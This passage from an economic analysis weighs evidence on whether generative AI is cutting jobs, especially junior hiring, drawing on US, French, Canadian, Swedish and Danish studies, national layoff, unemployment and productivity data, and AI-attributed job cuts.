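Hosseini and Lichtinger's main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at other firms from the change at adopters. For example, if junior employment fell by 12% at adopters and by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 9%, assuming adopters would otherwise have lost 3%. They estimated an effect of about 9% six quarters after the decline began in early 2023. They found no similar break in the trend for senior employment. They got almost the same estimate when they compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, which removes the effect of any shock that affects a firm's whole staff equally.

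As in the payroll study, the main change was a fall in hiring. Juniors at adopting firms also became less likely to leave, but that change was much smaller.

Pandemic over-hiring does not explain these results well. Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. If the adopters had hired unusually many juniors in 2021, the trends should have diverged then.

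Experiments have generally found that AI raises the productivity of inexperienced workers most, but Hosseini and Lichtinger explain why this need not make them more attractive to employers. AI takes over some junior tasks completely, and juniors finish the remaining ones faster, so a firm needs fewer juniors for the same output. Juniors gain only if AI also lets them do work that used to require someone senior. In job advertisements from firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior roles after 2023, but there was little sign of senior tasks moving into those roles.

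The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI tools could do much less than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected to automate the work later, although they can't test this directly with their data. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary. Some firms that adopted AI may also have left junior posts empty to pay for the AI specialists they were advertising for, rather than because AI could do the junior work.

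A writer in The Globe and Mail objected that the Harvard data showed the same trend whether or not firms adopted AI, suggesting that the wider economy was the cause. The economy may explain a decline common to all firms, but the 9% is the additional fall at firms that adopted AI, after subtracting that common decline.

A better objection is that the gap between adopters and other firms doesn't measure total job losses. Suppose each group employs 100 juniors. If adopters then employ nine fewer and the other firms hire those nine people, the gap is 18, but every junior still has a job. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their results don't automatically apply to the whole economy. They may also have missed some of AI's effect, because they counted firms where staff use AI informally as non-adopters.

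### France, Canada and Sweden

French researchers found a similar fall in hiring, but little sign that firms were shrinking. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts among 21- to 29-year-olds from January 2019 to March 2026. They combined official records of people starting and ending jobs with a survey of firms' AI use.

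By March 2026, permanent hires of young people in the most exposed occupations were 28% below their November 2022 level, compared with a fall of 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Employers were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and business analysts. If those 75,000 hires account for the whole 28% fall, a 7.5% fall would have removed about 20,000 of them, leaving about 55,000 that could be due to AI or something else specific to exposed occupations.

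Departures fell almost as much as hires, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. With the changes seen in the most exposed group, an occupation that used to gain 100 young people a year and lose 90 would gain 72 and lose 69, so it would still grow slightly. The harm falls on people trying to get in. It's also unclear whether hires or departures fell first, since a firm has fewer vacancies to fill when fewer staff leave.

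The French team found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. But in a survey of about 7,000 French firms early in 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. But employment can grow while hiring falls, as the French figures illustrate, so this finding doesn't establish what happened to beginners.

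A later Statistics Canada study looked directly at hiring and found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). A weak economy is one alternative explanation, and CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, found that slower growth clearly explained part of the problem for young Canadians.

Programming may be an exception in Canada. Statistics Canada found a large decline in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. The Institut du Québec (2026) also noted job losses among young IT workers since ChatGPT's release, but said nobody could establish that AI had caused them.

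Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reported that researchers attributed part of young people's difficulty finding work in Sweden to generative AI. They saw the clearest declines among software developers and customer service staff, two of the occupations that stand out in the Stanford data.

### Interest rates, remote work and a weak graduate market

Critics of the Stanford study have proposed several other causes. Fortune (2026) noted that economists at Google had blamed interest rates, which began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Others point to the end of the tech industry's pandemic hiring boom, remote work, or problems that affect graduates in general.

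Researchers can test such explanations by comparing occupations that are similarly affected by the suspected cause but differ in AI exposure. If interest rates caused the gap, for example, it should shrink among occupations that are about equally sensitive to rates. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates from firms with records since 2018.

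| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points | 5.3 points |
| All three together | 8.0 points | 5.7 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may be a poor guide to how the sharp rise of 2022 affected software companies or banks. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead checked how firms had responded to past unexpected changes in interest rates, and found that junior employment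 was no more sensitive at AI adopters than at other firms.

The end of the technology boom doesn't explain the gap either, at least on its own. The gap was about the same size when the Stanford team left out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. They do see a pandemic boom in exposed jobs generally. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had undone the boom by November 2022, so a return to normal doesn't explain the further decline of about 17 points.

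Remote work may also explain why firms hire fewer beginners. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home gain less from hiring them. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reported that two economists, Lambert and Schindler, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they took remote work into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll records and still found the link. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. The link also appears in payroll records for jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where remote work can hardly explain it.

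Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the plausible range is from slightly below zero to about 19 points. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35% graduates, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of education and AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

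Economists Rodgers and Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offer a simpler explanation, that beginners lose out when firms do little hiring or firing. A firm that recruits 100 people aged 22 each year and keeps them all will have 400 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts recruiting 80 a year instead, it will have 320 after four years, or 20% fewer, while its older staff keep their jobs. A hiring slowdown unrelated to AI could therefore produce a pattern very similar to the Stanford result.

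But a general hiring freeze should also hit beginners in jobs less exposed to AI, and their employment grew. Rodgers and Kassens' explanation could still hold if exposed jobs depended more on recruits in their early twenties because more of those jobs require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between more and less exposed jobs is similar among jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

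The payroll data also include too many large firms and too many exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at about 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly on education, health care and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. The finding is therefore much better supported for office jobs in business than for young workers as a whole.

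Summaries of the evidence also differ in emphasis. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other teams have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that concluded AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. AI could have caused a good part of the decline in office jobs exposed to AI and still not be the main reason that graduates in general are out of work.

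### Where experienced staff would come from

A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money at once, but somebody has to train beginners to become the experienced staff it will want later. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year, and 10% of those remaining in each group leave every year. After ten years, about 35 remain. If the profession takes on only 80, it will have about 28 people with ten years' experience, and employers won't be able to make up the difference quickly.

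Each firm has a reason to leave training to others. A beginner who takes two years to become fully useful may then move to a rival, which benefits from training the first employer paid for. Training beginners used to be worthwhile anyway because their routine work, such as reviewing contracts or fixing bugs, covered part of their salary. If AI does that work more cheaply, the employer gets less in return for the training.

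Demand for experience may also be growing. The Stanford team found faster employment growth among mid-career and senior workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice, such as how to settle a dispute or judge an unusual case. So far, AI seems less able to supply this knowledge than the kind found in textbooks.

But a shortage is not inevitable. In the example, the profession would still have about 35 experienced people if it took on 80 beginners and 8% left each year instead of 10%. Both the US and French studies found that young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, although people who change employer often stay in the same profession. If experienced staff become scarce, their pay should rise, which would give employers more reason to train beginners again. By the mid-2030s, AI may also do much of what senior staff do today, in which case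 firms would need fewer of them.

Some employers still seem to want beginners. IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, and Atlassian said it had tried to keep graduates when it cut 1,600 other jobs. These statements of intent from two companies don't show what employers in general are doing. The evidence against the worry would be stronger if firms that use AI heavily began to hire juniors faster than similar firms that don't, or if the tasks in junior jobs became more demanding while the number of those jobs did not fall.

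In Canada, unemployment among post-secondary students aged 20 to 24 was 8.2% in June, 4.1 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Canada's job market holds steady in June*. That is encouraging, but students looking for summer work aren't necessarily competing for the junior office jobs most exposed to AI.

### Missing junior jobs and announced layoffs

US employers attributed about 214,000 announced job cuts to AI between May 2023 and November 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. For comparison, a rough calculation suggests that people aged 22 to 25 would hold about 960,000 more jobs in the two most exposed groups if their employment in those jobs had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%. This assumes that 8 million people of that age work full-time in the United States and that 57% of them were in those two groups in November 2022,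 as in the payroll sample.

| Size of the true national gap | Missing jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds |
|---|---|
| The full payroll gap | about 960,000 |
| Half, roughly as after adjusting for education | about 480,000 |
| One-sixth, as in the government survey to 2024 | about 160,000 |

The two larger estimates are well above the number of AI-attributed cuts, and the smallest is somewhat below it. All three assume that AI caused the whole remaining gap. They also count a job as missing when someone took a less exposed job instead, and such moves widen the gap by adding to the comparison group. But the estimates leave out anyone over 25, and the AI-attributed cuts include some that AI didn't cause and some that employers haven't yet made.

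Hosseini and Lichtinger's results point towards the lower end. A 9% fall in junior employment at firms with 16% of all jobs would equal about 1.4% of all junior jobs, if those firms employ the same proportion of juniors as other firms. But their data end in early 2025, before the coding agents of 2026, and cover only firms that openly recruited people to introduce AI.

The UK firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected to make most of their AI-related job reductions by hiring fewer people. Together with the payroll data, this makes it more likely than not that AI has eliminated more jobs through unfilled junior posts than through announced layoffs. The difference could be small, and if most of the gap in the payroll data reflects a weak market for graduates, layoffs would account for more of the lost jobs.

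Graduates whom a company never hires don't get severance, whereas Atlassian gave the employees it laid off at least 16 weeks' pay. These graduates also have no way of knowing whether AI was the reason they weren't hired. Early earnings strongly influence lifetime earnings, as Hosseini and Lichtinger note, so starting a career a year or two late can cost a beginner far more than the salary missed in that time.

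## What employment data show

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, national statistics should eventually show it. People in occupations exposed to AI would lose their jobs more often and have higher unemployment, and employers would advertise fewer vacancies in those occupations. Productivity, or output per hour of work, would grow faster because fewer people would be producing the same output.

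By December 2026, US employment data showed little sign of job losses from AI. But the data are too coarse to detect layoffs on the scale that employers had attributed to AI, so they are much better evidence against mass replacement of workers than against any one company's account of its own cuts.

### Layoffs, unemployment and vacancies

US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to *Job Market* (Carter, 2026). That was about 1% of all employees, a rate that *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes as near historic lows.

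New claims for unemployment benefits, a more recent measure, are just as low. They fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Thanksgiving-week figures are hard to adjust for the season, but the four-week average was also only 194,000. That average has mostly been between 200,000 and 240,000 since 2022, according to a chart in Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026). Severance pay can delay claims in some states, but the 20 weeks of pay Block gave people it laid off in February ran out long before November.

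The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, who hold many of the office jobs most exposed to AI, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, which a wave of new layoffs would normally raise, fell by 623,000 over the year.

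The fall in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks because the labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, also shrank. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that it fell by 1 million in a year. The share of adults in it fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed the same and employment had been no different, unemployment would have been about 5.1%.

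Some of the missing million may have lost a job to AI and given up looking. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics says the share has changed little since January, before Block, Atlassian and Meta made their main cuts. Only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, and that number was falling.

Vacancies had begun to recover, reaching 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs in October, up from 4% the previous December. Unexpectedly, the increase came from two industries that do a lot of work AI can do. Irwin reports that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Together that is more than the 214,000 openings gained in the whole economy, so openings in other industries must have fallen overall.

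One good month isn't conclusive, and job postings don't always lead to hires. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. The September edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also found a 29% gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, down from 40% in July.

In the UK, as in the US, government data did not show an unusually high number of redundancies, The Irish Times reported in August. But UK job postings on Indeed were 12.6% lower in July than a year earlier, compared with a 2.8% drop in the US. Employers in both countries can buy the same AI tools, so the difference probably has more to do with the two economies than with AI.

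Economists call the American job market "low-hire, low-fire." AI could contribute to the low hiring without adding to layoffs or claims for unemployment benefits, since graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim them.

### Whether productivity has sped up

Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were automating large numbers of jobs, and that it was not accelerating. For example, producing the same output with 5% fewer hours of work would raise productivity by about 5%.

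The latest figures give its critics slightly more support. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, and the actual increase in the quarter was about 0.9%. Over the full year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is close to the US average since the late 1940s. Productivity must therefore have grown at an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the other three quarters.

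Productivity is a crude test, though. By November, employers had attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, equal to 0.09% of the 163.6 million people in work. If AI had replaced all those workers and output had not changed, productivity would have risen by about 0.09%. That is too small to detect in a figure that moves by a percentage point or more from one quarter to the next.

Some of the other ways AI can lead to layoffs would not raise productivity, at least at first. A company that closes a product line to pay for data centres, for example, produces less with fewer people. Weak productivity growth is therefore evidence against AI replacing workers on a wide scale, but not against companies cutting jobs to fund AI spending.

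### Exposed occupations compared with others

A national total can hide losses in a few occupations, so researchers also compare jobs AI could do with jobs it could not. The Yale Budget Lab does this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate.

*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in February that the Lab could see no disruption. A later analysis, which The Irish Times described in August, found that layoffs in the US information sector had been rising since December 2025, but the Lab could not link the rise directly to AI. It found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between occupations exposed to AI and others.

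Employment trends in AI-exposed occupations might have differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT, which would make a simple comparison between them misleading. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn allowed for such differences and still found no relationship between AI exposure and total employment, according to a review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

The information sector is especially relevant because it includes software publishers and web search companies. The table uses November 2026 employment figures from Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), with percentages calculated from them.

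| Industry | Jobs | Change in 12 months | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.74 million | −109,000 | −3.8% |
| Financial activities | 9.08 million | −103,000 | −1.1% |
| Professional and business services | 22.59 million | +197,000 | +0.9% |
| All three | 34.41 million | −15,000 | 0.0% |

A loss of nearly 4% in a year is large, and it came as technology companies were announcing cuts. But the information sector also includes film, broadcasting and telecommunications, which have had their own troubles. Wolf Richter, who writes the website, blames pandemic over-hiring first and AI second. He adds that many of these workers moved to similar work at workplaces that the statistics count in another industry. Some of the 109,000 jobs may therefore have reappeared in the third row, though that row includes cleaners and refuse collectors as well as programmers.

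*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the state's unemployment claims by the AI exposure of each person's former occupation. It shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers through May 2026. Among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, however, claims rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and stayed high. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in the technology industries.

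We would expect this pattern if technology companies were cutting jobs because of AI, but also if they were correcting their pandemic hiring, which took place in the same region and occupations. In the tracker's September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% or 9.1%, depending on whether the researchers defined exposure by what AI could do or by what people use it for.

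Other studies have different results, partly because they measure different outcomes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment grew more in exposed sectors up to 2024. Results for new graduates also conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found initial employment down by 5 percentage points among the most exposed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment in summer 2026.

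AI might also hold down pay instead of removing jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. It found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by paying less rather than by employing fewer people. The effect was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for the highest, so it does not describe well what happened to well-paid programmers. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a later slowdown may have other causes.

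### What the forecasters concluded

Oxford Economics published *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* on 7 January 2026, before any of the year's large layoffs. It accepted anecdotal evidence that AI was already eliminating some jobs, but found that firms did not seem to be replacing workers "on a significant scale". It also doubted that AI would raise unemployment much over the next few years.

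Oxford Economics noted that employers cited traditional reasons for layoffs far more often than AI. That was true in 2025, but from March to July 2026 US employers cited AI more than any other single reason. The firm's wider conclusion has held up better, since unemployment has fallen and productivity is growing at an ordinary pace.

Lightcast reached much the same view with nine more months of data. Its economist Elena Magrini told Human Resources Director in October that there were narratives of AI replacing workers "en masse", but that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her statement concerns mass replacement, so it does not rule out replacement at particular companies.

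Much of the reassuring US evidence also comes from one source, the Current Population Survey. The unemployment rate, the Yale Budget Lab's comparison and Fairlie and Wu's study all rely on it, so they aren't three independent confirmations. The survey is large, but its sample for a single occupation can be small. If each person interviewed represents 2,500 people, an occupation of 500,000 has only about 200 in the sample. A 5% fall in its employment would remove about ten of them, a change that could easily happen by chance.

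### Employment at firms that use AI

Firm-level data avoid some of this dilution. The Irish Times cites a 2026 paper which found that the companies using AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it. These firms may well have been growing already, so the increase does not rule out AI replacing some workers. A company with rising orders has money to spend on new tools and a reason to try them, and it would have hired more people in any case.

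A 10% rise in hiring over the two years after a company adopts AI can be consistent with a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on how fast its hiring was already growing. If hiring had been growing by 5% a year, we would expect a rise of about 10% even if the tools had no effect. If it had been growing by 8% a year, we would expect a rise of about 17%, so a 10% rise would mean that the company hired roughly 6% fewer people than it would have without AI.

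Hiring more people is also different from employing more, because more people may be leaving too.

Hosseini and Lichtinger dealt with part of the problem by comparing adopters with firms that had been growing at the same pace. They found a decline in junior staff, while the French team found no difference in total employment. Both findings can be true if firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners but don't shrink much overall.

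The most detailed evidence on individual workers comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time. Ordinary growth could offset a saving of this size, since a firm whose output grew by 3% would need as many staff as before.

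These surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when most people were using chatbots to draft text or answer questions. They are good evidence of what those tools did and of how long a popular technology can take to affect payrolls, but they provide little evidence about the coding agents that Block credited in 2026.

### AI-attributed cuts beside ordinary layoffs

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI through November, or about 12,900 a month. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) reports 1.6 million US layoffs and discharges in September. Most of these have ordinary causes, such as a restaurant closing or a building project ending.

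| National figure | Usual size | AI-attributed cuts | Cuts as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges in a month | 1.6 million | about 12,900 | 0.8% |
| New benefit claims in a week | 194,000 | about 3,000 | 1.5% |
| People unemployed | 6.9 million | 142,393 (11 months) | 2.1% |
| People employed | 163.6 million | 142,393 (11 months) | 0.09% |

The shares in the table are high estimates of AI's effect because they count every announced cut as a layoff that has already happened in the United States. The last two rows also count everyone laid off as still without a job. Even the record 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May equalled only 2.4% of a normal month's layoffs.

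Companies announced more AI-related cuts than ever before while the national layoff rate stayed near a historic low, so both sides of the public argument can be citing accurate numbers. Employers would have to lay off about 160,000 more people a month, 12 times the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts, to raise the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest change the published figure records.

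The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 would probably not show up in the household survey either, because they total fewer than 200,000. The number of unemployed people fell by that amount between October and November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics described it as little changed, because a sample can produce such a difference by chance.

A larger effect could also go unnoticed if it built up slowly. In the year before November, US employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month. If AI had eliminated 300,000 jobs over those 12 months, the average without those losses would have been 92,000. Economists would find either figure unremarkable, and they cannot observe the second. The bureau's revisions to September and October alone lowered its earlier estimates by 78,000 jobs.

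National totals also combine jobs that AI removes with jobs it creates, so a programmer's layoff and an electrician's new job at a data centre cancel out. Manufacturing employment rose by 104,000 over the year and construction by 93,000, and Wolf Street attributes part of both gains to the boom in AI infrastructure. If AI spending created half of those jobs, that half would offset about two-thirds of the cuts that employers attributed to AI.

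### One company and the national totals

Block's 4,000 job cuts equal about 0.25% of the layoffs in an ordinary US month. The national figures would look the same whether the company's tools now do all the work of the people who left or Jack Dorsey invented the AI explanation to cover years of over-hiring. Only evidence from inside the company, such as which tasks software has taken over, can distinguish between these explanations.

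National totals are relevant to claims about many companies at once. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes by February 2027. If employers with just 10% of US workers had cut 40% of their staff over a year, they would have laid off about 6.5 million people, or 545,000 a month, raising the country's layoffs by a third. Unemployment benefit claims would also have risen, even if many people found new jobs quickly. Layoffs were at 1% of employment in October and claims were at their lowest in decades, so no increase close to this size had begun by the start of December.
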